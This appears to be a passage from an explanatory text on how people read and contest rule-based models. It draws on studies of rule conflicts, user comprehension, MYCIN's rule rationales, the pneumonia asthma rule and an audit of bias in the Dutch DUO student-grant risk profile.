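They also tested Anchors, a post-hoc tool that explains a black box's prediction with a rule meant to be sufficient for it. On Lending Club data, where the models predicted bad loans, between 1% and 9% of pairs of anchors for opposite predictions overlapped, depending on the black box. Two such anchors cannot both be sufficient, because a borrower who met the conditions of both would have to get two different predictions. Replacing a readable model with a black box and explaining it with rules therefore does not eliminate conflicting rules.

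### Rules that add up to a score

Some models need no tie-breaker because every applicable rule adds to or subtracts from a score. RuleFit takes rules from many trees and gives each rule a weight, while FIGS grows a few trees and adds their results. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) shows how hard the individual rules can be to interpret.

In a FIGS model of hepatitis survival, one rule adds 0.192 to the score for patients with bilirubin of at most 13.5 and albumin of at most 28.5. Another subtracts 0.022 for patients with bilirubin of at most 16.5 and the same limit on albumin. The second rule covered 91 patients in the training data, and 87 of them also met the first. Someone who read only the second rule would conclude that these blood values lower the score, but for those 87 patients the two rules together raise it by 0.17.

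RuleFit produced a similar pair of rules on a dataset about crabs. Each rule covered 38 crabs, and they had 36 in common, but their weights were −1.23 and +0.17. As many as 35 rules applied to a single crab. Krishnamoorthy regards the scores as mathematically correct, but the problem is how much work it takes to trace one.

The proposed remedy is a source-disjoint tree ensemble, a group of trees in which no two trees use the same original variable. The algorithm first builds candidate features from the raw variables, including some that combine two of them, and then grows shallow trees one after another. Once a tree has used bilirubin, for instance, no later tree may use it, alone or in combination. Finally, the algorithm discards the provisional leaf values and fits new weights for all the leaves together, dropping those that contribute little. Because each case reaches one leaf per tree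 and no two trees share a variable, two trees can no longer assign opposing weights based on the same blood test.

Features that no tree used can still enter the score directly, and several of them may share a variable. A stricter version also forbids that.

Krishnamoorthy tested the method on 12 datasets, most of them medical, and scored it on how well it ranked positive cases above negative ones. It averaged 0.830, against 0.838 for XGBoost and 0.853 for explainable boosting machines, and both differences were statistically significant. The stricter version averaged a further 0.018 lower. On a heart disease dataset, though, a reviewer would have to read only about 75 conditions to inspect the whole model, compared with 1,247 for XGBoost. RuleFit had only 64, but it does not guarantee that its rules won't conflict. Krishnamoorthy counted conditions and did not test whether people found the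 models easier to check.

Using separate variables in each tree does not make any one leaf a sufficient reason for the decision. In a lender's model of this kind, one tree might subtract a fixed number of points for the combination of Dana's short time in the job and lack of a home. Dana would know exactly how much those two facts counted together, but would need the points from all the other trees to know whether changing either fact would be enough to get the loan.

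## How well do people understand rule-based models when they read them?

A program can work out exactly which facts settled a decision. Experiments are needed to find out whether a person can do the same from the printed rules, and the answer depends on the task. Dana may want to apply the loan list to the facts in the file, predict what it would do with different facts, or notice that it has made a mistake. Dana may also find a rule convincing without being able to do any of these things.

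Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. No model is easier to apply than one that always predicts the most common outcome, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

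### Running the model on one case

The layout of a model affects how well people can apply it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several features in one formula. According to *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022), 51 non-experts used the models to classify cases. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with the other formats, and voted tables the easiest to use.

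A decision table gives each combination of answers its own row. The lender's policy looks like this, with a dash where an answer makes no difference:

| Missed payment | Income below 30,000 | Homeowner | Under one year in job | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | – | – | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | – | Approve |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | No | No | No | Approve |
| No | – | Yes | – | Approve |
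| No | – | No | Yes | Refuse |
| No | – | No | No | Approve |

Dana only has to find the row that fits, the sixth. The table has no "else" to keep track of, and no two rows can apply to the same person. It has the same seven cases as the lender's tree, so if tables are easier to use, that is presumably because of the layout and not a smaller model. It also has the tree's redundancy, since Dana's row still includes the good payment record.

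The size of a model also affects how well people understand it. Huysmans and colleagues found that people gave more wrong answers, took longer and felt less confident with larger models, although the link was weaker in parts of the study. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that the participants may have known little about the subject of the data, which could have made the large models harder to understand. They also report that Piltaver and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, found a clear relationship between the complexity of trees and how well people understood them. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 70 students made predictions with rule models for credit card data. They took less than half as long with models from a method that favours small models and concise rules as with models from two older methods that don't.

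*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested which kinds of complexity in a model slow readers down. The 900 participants, recruited online, worked with decision sets about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, a subject nobody had prior knowledge of. The researchers wrote the rules by hand. The sets varied in the number and length of their lines for some participants, in how many new concepts they introduced for others, and in how often they repeated the same conditions for a third group.

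New concepts slowed people down most. Each one added about six seconds to the time people needed to answer correctly, while each extra line added about one second. The effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two subject areas, food and medicine. Repeating conditions made no significant difference. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), an earlier version of the research, also found that repetition mattered much less than new concepts and extra lines.

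Lage and colleagues were surprised to find that naming a new concept slowed readers down. Suppose the lender defines an "unsettled applicant" as someone who does not own a home and has been in their job for less than a year, and uses that term in its rules. The rules become shorter, but the reader has to look up the definition. Participants were roughly 8 to 13 seconds faster when the conditions were written out in full wherever they applied. A lender that wants people to understand its rules may therefore do better to repeat the two conditions each time.

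Lage and colleagues conclude that designers should worry more about length and new concepts than about overlap between rules. Lakkaraju's method tries to minimise that overlap. The advice from Lage and colleagues is about helping people read rules faster, which does not help them when two rules conflict.

None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy, but this is weak evidence that complex rules are harmless. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they analysed only 367 of the 900 people. Almost all the others had failed the practice questions. Many were probably rushing to get paid, as the researchers suggest, but the results still describe only people who had shown they could use a decision set. The results may not hold for a lender's applicants, who don't have to pass such a test before they are refused.

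### Describing the whole model and predicting a changed case

Describing everyone a model would put in a class is harder than checking its prediction for one person. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the harder task with 47 students on a data-mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either a decision set or a decision list for diagnosing diseases, and had to describe in plain language all the patients to whom the model would assign a given disease. The descriptions were correct 81% of the time for the decision set but only 17% of the time for the decision list. Correct descriptions of the list took an average of 397 seconds to write, compared with 113 for the set, and used 121 words, compared with 31.

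Students who read the list often forgot the effect of earlier rules. In an example list from the paper, the third rule predicts diabetes for people aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a threshold. A correct description of the diabetes patients has to exclude anyone the first two rules assigned to lung cancer or depression. Some students also confused the classes, writing for instance that a patient without a diagnosis of lung cancer was likely to have depression.

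The students did better at judging whether given facts were enough to settle a case. They answered true-or-false questions such as whether one could be "absolutely sure" that a smoker with a respiratory illness had lung cancer. In the paper's example set, the answer is no, because the rule also requires an age of at least 50. Students with the decision set answered 97% of these questions correctly and those with the list answered 82%, though guessing alone would have produced about 50%. So people can often check a proposed reason even when they would struggle to find one themselves.

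The experiment does not isolate the effect of the format, because different algorithms learned the set and the list, and the resulting models differed in content. The students who had the list may have had a harder model to describe. A fairer test would present the same policy in both formats, as with the lender's list and its equivalent decision set.

The marking may also have favoured decision sets. In the example set, one rule predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and another predicts diabetes for smokers aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a threshold. A 65-year-old smoker can meet both rules, in which case the tie-breaker determines the prediction. The marking guidelines required students to explain every rule for the disease correctly, but did not mention tie-breaking. A student could therefore have received full marks for a description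 that was wrong about patients who meet both rules.

In some questions, Lage and colleagues gave participants a case and a recommendation, changed one fact, and asked whether the recommendation would go from right to wrong or the reverse. Someone contesting a decision would need the same skill. Participants were less accurate on these questions than on the other two types in the study. In the experiments on length, they also took about 14 to 21 seconds longer than on questions that only asked what the rules recommended. The researchers think participants probably had to work through the rules for the original facts before they could assess the change.

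Omar faced a harder version of this question because he had to correct two facts to get the loan, whereas Lage and colleagues changed only one at a time.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

Readable models would be especially valuable if they helped people catch errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The models were linear, which means that they multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added the results. The simpler model used two features:

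price = constant + 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet

The other model used eight features. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. But on ordinary apartments, they did not follow those predictions any more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following the model would have made their own estimates more accurate.

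The researchers then included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula overpriced it by adding the full amount for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see a formula corrected this price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

The difference disappeared when participants had to estimate the price themselves before seeing the model, and largely disappeared when a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suggest that the formula had overwhelmed people with information and distracted them from the apartment itself.

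These experiments undermine the assumption that people will notice a model's mistakes because they can see how it works, but they do not show that readable rules make errors harder to notice. Someone using a linear formula has to do arithmetic with large numbers, whereas someone reading the loan list checks a few yes-or-no conditions, which may leave more attention for the case. The researchers say that decision trees and rule lists might produce different results.

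Rules could distract people in the same way. Nothing prompts a loan officer who follows the list to R3 to ask whether Dana did the same work before the takeover. The officer might notice the exception more easily if they had to assess the application before seeing the list's decision, or if they received a warning about employers that had recently changed owners.

Being able to see how a model works can still help someone who is looking for flaws. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see that the formula gave bathrooms too much weight. They note that this flaw would have been harder to find in a black box. An auditor could read the loan list in the same way to look for applicants it would treat badly.

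None of the experiments described here asked people to contest a decision about themselves. Dana knows more about the relevant job history than these participants knew about the apartments, and has a stronger reason to look for a mistake. But the participants practised on ten apartments and learned the true price after each one. Applicants rarely see how a lender decides other cases, so they have less chance to learn what an unusual decision looks like.

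### Finding a rule convincing

Researchers often assume that people prefer short rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this by showing pairs of rules to people recruited online and asking which rule in each pair was more plausible. The longer and shorter rules in a pair covered similar numbers of cases. In one pair, for example, both rules predicted that a mushroom was edible, but one had a single condition, about odour, and the other had four, about gills, stalk, ring and spores.

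Researchers collected 1,002 judgments of rules on four subjects and measured whether people's preference for a rule rose with its length, on a scale from −1 to 1. People tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms (0.37) and about the quality of life in cities (0.20). Length made no significant difference for traffic accidents and films, so people did not prefer shorter rules on any of the four subjects.

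Earlier research also suggests that readers who know the subject tend to prefer larger models. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study in which medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree because they were too short. In another, 100 students judged larger models easier to understand when they knew the subject and smaller models easier when they didn't.

Some people may prefer long rules because they misread the word "and". *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) discusses a psychology experiment in which about a quarter of participants took "and" to combine two groups, as in "he invited friends and colleagues". Someone who read R1 this way would think that the lender refuses everyone with a missed payment and everyone with a low income. They would then think that each added condition makes the rule cover more people, when it actually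 makes it cover fewer.

To test this explanation, Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment and added questions about "and" to the entry quiz. The quiz's failure rate rose from 11% to 31% for the rules about cities and from 13% to 44% for the rules about mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules about cities disappeared. The preference for longer rules about mushrooms fell only from 0.37 to 0.28, so misreading "and" cannot fully explain it.

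These failure rates suggest that members of the public may misread rules sent to them. The participants had good records on earlier online tasks and lived in English-speaking countries, yet many failed a quiz that included questions about "and". Kliegr and colleagues suggest clearer wording, such as "and also", or a visual layout, such as a tree. For R1, the lender could write "refuse only if both of these are true".

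A plausible explanation can also work against people who might have grounds to contest a decision. Kliegr and colleagues warn that repeating the same information in redundant rules or conditions can make it seem more believable. A refusal letter that lists every condition on a long path through a tree could therefore discourage Dana from objecting, even though some of those conditions had no effect on the decision. Fürnkranz and colleagues did not test refusal letters, and people who have just been refused a loan may be less easily convinced by the rule behind the refusal.

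### Nine out of ten, or eight hundred out of a thousand?

Kliegr and colleagues review twenty cognitive biases that could affect how people read learned rules. They ran no new experiments, and they call for tests of whether the findings on these biases, which come from psychology, apply to machine learning. One of the biases, insensitivity to sample size, leads people to trust a high percentage without considering how many cases it came from.

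Suppose a lender has two rules for refusing loans. Nine of the ten past borrowers who met the first rule's conditions defaulted, so the lender reports that the rule is 90% accurate. The second rule is 80% accurate, since 800 of the 1,000 past borrowers who met its conditions defaulted. The 90% figure is much less reliable because it is based on only ten borrowers, even though it makes the first rule look stronger.

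To see why, suppose that the true default rate among people who meet a rule's conditions is only 60%. The chance that at least nine out of ten such borrowers default is

10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4 + 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.046

or about 1 in 22. A learning algorithm may test thousands of possible rules. Among 1,000 rules like this one, about 46 would seem to be at least 90% accurate by luck, and an algorithm that picks rules by percentage alone would favour them. With 1,000 borrowers, the expected number of defaults would be 600, give or take about 15. Luck could not plausibly produce 800.

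An applicant refused under the 90% rule therefore has a good objection, because the rule is based on only ten people. But the applicant can't discover this if the rule is printed with just a percentage. Kliegr and colleagues recommend giving the numbers of cases, because psychologists have found that people make fewer errors with counts than with percentages.

Showing people the counts behind a rule may not be enough to make them consider the amount of evidence. In another experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people pairs of rules, with the number of films each rule covered, the number it classified correctly, and the percentage. One rule was right about 518 of 995 films (52%) and another about 29 of 55 (53%). Across all the pairs, people tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage, and the amount of evidence had no significant effect. Since the percentage appeared beside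 the counts, the experiment does not show what people would have done with counts alone. A lender could also explain that a result from ten borrowers is uncertain.

### Short rules in a very long model

Most of these experiments used models that fit on a screen, but many rule-based models are far too long for that. A random forest can be one of them, because every path through every tree is a rule. *RuleExplorer* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a random forest for credit card applications with 200 trees and 7,085 rules. At five seconds per rule, reading them all once would take nearly ten hours. The paper's second example, a model of stock prices with 81,000 rules, would take more than 112 hours.

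Even a person who read all the rules would not know how they combine. Each credit card applicant follows one path through each of the 200 trees, so 200 rules contribute to every decision. Any one of them may be short and clear, but it casts only one of the 200 votes.

Visual tools are meant to make such models manageable. *RuleMatrix* (2018) presents rules as a table, with a row for each rule and a column for each feature. Nine people aged 22 to 30 tested it on 20 rules extracted from a neural network that predicted diabetes. They took just under 15 minutes on average to complete 12 tasks, but one had trouble understanding that a rule applies only when all its conditions are met.

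RuleExplorer uses a similar table for much larger models. It first shows 80 rules, chosen partly because together they imitate the model and partly because some of them are unusual. Users can sort the rules, select a few to see others like them, and look up the past cases each rule covers. Earlier tools often left rare rules out of their summaries, but RuleExplorer users can still reach them.

Rare rules can reveal errors in the data. A bank account manager who used the tool on the credit card model found a rule that approved young, single, unemployed applicants with medium to low incomes. It covered only one past applicant, an 18-year-old whose record listed ten years of work experience. The manager decided the bank should not have approved this person and corrected the outcome in the training data. Another rule approved applicants with some debt and a low credit score if they had a driving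 licence, apparently because most of the past applicants it covered also had a decent income and no earlier defaults.

The manager and a data scientist examined the 20 most unusual rules and traced two to wrong outcomes in the data and 16 to misleading associations of this kind. After they corrected the data, added examples and retrained the model, its accuracy rose from 83.6% to 88.6%. The test data included artificial applicants whose correct outcomes the same two experts had chosen, so part of the improvement may reflect closer agreement with their judgment.

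RuleExplorer helps experts get an overview, find suspicious rules and trace them to their source, but it does not let a person understand the model as a whole. The 80 starting rules made the same prediction as the full credit card model in about 95% of test cases, and the figure was only about 84% for one model of wine quality. Someone who relied on the starting rules alone could therefore learn a reason that the full model did not use. Li and colleagues have not yet compared how well people understand models with RuleExplorer and with other tools.

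Their users were also professionals who could inspect the training data and retrain the model. A refused applicant could usually do neither, and would be more interested in whether a different fact would change the decision. RuleExplorer cannot yet answer such what-if questions, though one of the experts asked for this feature. The lender can answer them by correcting the applicant's file and running the model again, without displaying any of the 7,085 rules.

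## Do the rules say why they are there?

Dana can learn from the loan list that the lender refuses people who own no home and have been in their jobs for under one year. The list gives no reason for refusing them. A description of a decision shows which facts and rules produced it, but to justify the decision, the lender would also need good reasons for having those rules.

Work on explaining AI mostly supplies descriptions. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, find that researchers explain either how a model functions in general or how it behaved in a particular case. They warn that explaining a single decision is no evidence that the model as a whole is acceptable. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, report that some scholars think only justifications fully support contesting a decision. A description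 is enough for Dana to get a wrong date corrected, but Dana needs to know what R3 is for to argue that it should have an exception or should not exist.

### The tetracycline rule

MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics by applying rules that came from physicians. When it asked a question, a doctor could type "why", and it displayed the rule that would use the answer. Typing "why" again displayed the rule that would use the first rule's conclusion. A doctor could thus trace a question about a patient's weakened defences, rule by rule, to the bacteria that might be causing meningitis.

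William Clancey, a computer scientist on the project, tried to use the same rules to teach medical students and found that they were not enough. As an example, Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." MYCIN could print every word of it. Looking back in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls knowing what all the words meant but not understanding why the rule was correct. The missing reasons form a chain:

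1. In a young child, tetracycline builds up in the growing bones.
2. This discolours the teeth, and can blacken the permanent ones.
3. Black teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
4. Doctors should therefore not give tetracycline to young children.

The first two steps are medical facts, but the third is a judgement about what matters. A doctor who knows the whole chain also knows when to break the rule. Clancey points out that tetracycline won't kill a young patient but an infection might, so a doctor may have to prescribe the drug despite the damage to the teeth. Someone with only the printed rule might suppose the drug is deadly to children. Dana's argument about the company takeover had the same problem, because it depended on the purpose of R3, which the rule doesn't state.

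Wallis and Shortliffe describe another MYCIN rule of this sort. It guides the choice of carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic, but omits the reason, which is that the two drugs reinforce each other against certain serious infections.

### What else MYCIN's rules left out

Clancey calls the reasons behind a rule "support knowledge." Some of MYCIN's rules need little of it, because they follow from a definition, the known properties of an organism, or an everyday fact, such as the fact that male patients are not pregnant. Causal rules need more, because they depend on a process in the body. Doctors understand some of these processes well, but other causal rules record only a correlation that nobody can yet explain.

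MYCIN also lacked structural knowledge, which is knowledge of how its concepts relate to one another. One rule linked a low white blood cell count to three kinds of bacteria but did not record that a low count is a sign of a weakened immune system, so the link looks arbitrary.

Strategic knowledge concerns the order in which to investigate a case, and the people who wrote MYCIN's rules had included some of it as if it were medical conditions. One rule about meningitis applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The age limit was there only to spare the doctor a pointless question, on the assumption that children are not alcoholics. A reader could easily conclude instead that alcoholism affects the cause of meningitis only in adults. In other cases, the order of questions reflected no strategy. MYCIN tried the rules for a given question in the order in which people had entered them,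 and this was often the only reason it asked one thing before another.

Even the numbers in the rules were hard to interpret. For patients taking steroids, one rule gave *E. coli* a certainty of 0.4 as a possible cause of meningitis. Clancey explains that such numbers generally combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment, so it would have been a mistake to read 0.4 as a 40% chance.

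### Putting the reasons back

Clancey proposed recording support, structure and strategy explicitly instead of leaving them implicit in the rules. NEOMYCIN, a successor to MYCIN, separated general strategies, such as considering common causes before unusual ones, from the medical facts. Reorganising MYCIN's rules this way took many hours of consultation with the people who wrote them, because they had to help work out what each condition was for.

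Another program gave reasons for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules about bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, and that it weakens the patient's defences. The reader still had to know how the organisms get from the lungs to the brain's lining.

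Any such explanation has to stop somewhere. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could continue down to the theory of chemical bonds, but Clancey observes that people are usually satisfied once an explanation reaches an idea they already know. Their satisfaction doesn't show that the explanation is true. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because bacteria "eat" glucose. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but the rule is sound, and the explanation still helps students remember it.

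Experts may not know the reasons either. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't. A credit committee that wrote R3 years ago might not be able to justify it either. By 1993 Clancey had stopped treating justifications as objective proof that a rule is correct. He preferred to call them design rationales, which should record what was wrong with an earlier version. People can find any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances change.

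### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

A rule that an algorithm learns from data has no author who can explain why it is there. In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes tests of eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a rule-learning program in the project learned from one of the datasets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

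The rule described the records correctly. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that kept their death rate low. Suppose, with invented figures, that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, that 5% of those with asthma die when they get intensive care, and that 25% of those with asthma would die at home. An algorithm can correctly learn from the records that patients with asthma do better than average, because the records contain the 11% and the 5%. To decide whom to admit, the hospital needs the 25%, which the records don't contain.

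The project's rule-learning researchers had recognised the general problem. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) warn that all the patients in their data were in hospital, so any model learned from those data relies on the assumption that low-risk patients would do no worse at home. The doctors wanted at least 99% of the patients labelled "low risk" to survive, and one set of rules met that target. It labelled 1,521 of 4,352 test patients low risk, and 15 of those 1,521 died. This test could not check the assumption about home care, because the test patients had also been treated in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues planned a further evaluation with data that included people treated at home.

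### Catching the rule

Because the rule was readable, the team could see that it was dangerous and remove it. They concluded that the project's neural networks had surely learned the same pattern, and might have learned others that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received more intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. For real patients, they therefore chose logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

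They gave up some accuracy to be cautious. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 at ranking patients by risk, and logistic regression scored 0.77. On the data Cooper and colleagues describe, the gap was only about 0.02.

This is strong evidence for readable models, but recognising that the rule was wrong also required knowing that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so someone with no medical knowledge could have understood the rule and accepted it. A reader also has to find the rule. Caruana and colleagues call it easy to recognise, but the rule-based models that Cooper and colleagues tested contained between 90 and 427 rules.

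About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable additive model on the same 14,199 records and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but said that this needed investigation. According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s program had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody reading its rules could have noticed the problem.

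Medical knowledge was even less help in explaining the effect of age. Doctors can see on a graph of the additive model that the risk of death jumps at 67 and again at 86, but they can't tell from the graph whether to trust those jumps. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be an artifact of the model.

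It is also unclear how to repair a rule like the one about asthma. Deleting it would make the model treat patients with asthma like everyone else, although their risk at home is much higher than average. A hospital would do better to add a rule that admits them. But either change could make the model look less accurate on the old records, because most patients with asthma in those records survived.

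### Understanding a rule without seeing why it should hold

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if people can inspect it but cannot understand it, like the random forest of 7,085 rules in the previous section. A model is nonintuitive if people understand its rules but cannot see why the patterns behind them should hold. The loan list is easy to understand, but it could still be nonintuitive.

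An organisation can deal with inscrutable rules by describing them clearly. If the rules are nonintuitive, people need to know why they are what they are, and a clearer description will not explain that.

Selbst and Barocas use "nonintuitive" only for patterns that people cannot judge by intuition at all. The tetracycline rule does not qualify, because it makes sense once explained. The asthma rule was counterintuitive, meaning that it contradicted what doctors expected, which is why they caught it. The jump in risk at 86 is closer to nonintuitive, as is the correlation Bayamlıoğlu mentions between the length of a person's screen name and their credit risk.

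Selbst and Barocas argue that people who demand explanations usually rely on intuition, without acknowledging it, to judge whether a model should do what it does. Intuition works for rules that are obviously sound or obviously wrong, but not for true patterns that are "simply strange". Machine learning is most valuable when it finds such patterns.

### Documenting the choices behind a model

Selbst and Barocas therefore propose that developers document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. The finished rules omit much of this information. Suppose the lender's records show that it wanted to use years in the same occupation, but used time with the current employer because its application form had no question about occupation. Dana could then argue that R3 is only a substitute for years in the same occupation, and that old payslips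 can prove nine years of the same work.

Documentation can also help people who lack specialist knowledge. Ambrosino and colleagues warn that all their patients were in hospital, which the rules themselves don't show. This warning gives even readers who know nothing about asthma a reason to doubt every rule that labels patients "low risk".

But a careful process can still produce a bad rule, and Selbst and Barocas claim only that documentation can sometimes justify a model. The lender would also be documenting its own choices, and it might leave out the ones that look worst.

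### Does a useful rule have to make sense?

A defender of statistical rules could reply that it is too strict to require a reason for every rule. Doctors follow rules they cannot justify, and some medical knowledge is only a reliable correlation. A lender that dropped every rule it could not explain would lose some accurate predictions. It might also keep false rules that sound right, since the experiments with readers showed that people can find a rule plausible for poor reasons. If applicants with long screen names defaulted more often year after year, the lender could cite that record to defend a rule about screen names.

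But the asthma rule had a good record too. The pattern has to hold once people act on it. Loan data can have the same problem. If loan officers had always required a guarantor from applicants with a missed payment, those applicants might have repaid better than average, and an algorithm could learn that a missed payment is a good sign. A lender that then approved such people without a guarantor would lose money.

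A lender can test for this by lending to some of the people a rule would refuse and seeing how many repay. Hospitals can rarely run such a test because, as Caruana and colleagues note, changing patients' care just to collect better data is usually unethical. So they rely more on doctors who know why a pattern exists.

Even if the test showed that people like Dana default more often, the lender would still have to justify R3 by arguing that the extra risk is a good enough reason to refuse them. The tetracycline rule similarly depends on the judgement that black teeth are worth avoiding.

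## Can a simple risk profile discriminate without its users noticing?

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs) used a simple risk profile to choose which students to check for grant fraud. The profile scored students on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home. It rated students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Unlike the rule about asthma, none of these criteria looked odd. For example, a student who lives near their parents can more easily pretend to have moved out than one who lives across the country.

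Students who live away from home get a larger grant. The difference could reach about €2,000 a year, according to PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), commissioned by the Dutch education ministry (Ministerie van OCW). The ministry and DUO developed the profile after news reports in 2009 that some students claimed the larger grant while living with their parents. DUO then used the profile to score more than 350,000 students.

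### From a score to a home visit

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

score = education factor × (points for age and distance + correction)

The education factor is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points come from a table and range from 120 for students aged 18 or under who share a postcode with their parents to 5 for students aged 25 or over who live more than 50 kilometres away. The correction can add as many as 30 points for some students over 20, depending on their age in official records and how long they have lived away from home. A score of 60 to 79 means high risk, and 80 or more means very high risk.

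Without a correction, the formula gives these results:

| Student | Distance to parents | Calculation | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18, lowest vocational levels | 800 m | 1.2 × 100 = 120 | Very high |
| Aged 22, lowest vocational levels | 3 km | 1.2 × 65 = 78 | High |
| Aged 22, university | 3 km | 0.8 × 65 = 52 | Medium |
| Aged 22, university | 60 km | 0.8 × 15 = 12 | Very low |

Apart from the correction, the profile amounts to 160 if-then rules, one for each combination of education, age group and distance. Exactly one rule applies to any student whose distance is known. Even so, PwC says the three factors are added, whereas Holstege and colleagues multiply by the education factor.

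The score was the first of four steps described in a November 2024 letter to parliament, Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2024). In the second, DUO staff worked through the list and decided whom to visit, starting with the highest scores, according to the ministry's March 2024 letter, also titled *Studiefinanciering* (2024). They skipped student houses, couples and care institutions. Reasons for a visit included too many residents for the floor space, a short distance to the parents, and registration at a relative's address, although students living with relatives could receive the grant. Distance to the parents therefore counted twice, in the score and in the selection.

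Inspectors hired by DUO then visited the address or questioned neighbours. Finally, DUO read their report and decided whether the student lived there. If it concluded that the student did not, it reclaimed the extra money and could add a fine.

### Measuring what DUO did not record

DUO had no data on students' origins, so it could not compare how the profile treated different groups. PwC used neighbourhoods as a substitute, comparing students who lived where at least 40% of residents had a migration background with all other students. It applied the 80% rule, which US government bodies have used since 1978 to detect bias in selection. The rule divides the majority's selection rate by the minority's, and a result below 0.8 counts as disproportionate. If DUO selected 4% of the majority and 6% of the minority, the result would be 0.67.

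By this measure, the problem lay mainly in the selection by staff. The profile failed the test in only some years. But measuring by neighbourhood makes differences between groups look smaller, because each neighbourhood contains students of many origins.

Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, later linked DUO's records to data on students' origins. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, analysed the linked data and found the twofold difference in high-risk ratings. The ministry sent this analysis to parliament in May 2024 and acknowledged that the bias appeared to be stronger than PwC's research had suggested (Ministerie van OCW, *Studiefinanciering*, 2024).

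The difference arose because the profile's conditions were proxies, meaning they were correlated with origin. In the 2014 data that Holstege and colleagues examined, vocational students and students living within 10 kilometres of their parents were more likely than others to have a non-European background. Age mostly had the opposite effect, because the profile gave younger students more points and students over 22 were more likely to have such a background. Someone reading the scoring table could not have worked out which effect was larger without knowing how many students of each origin were in each category.

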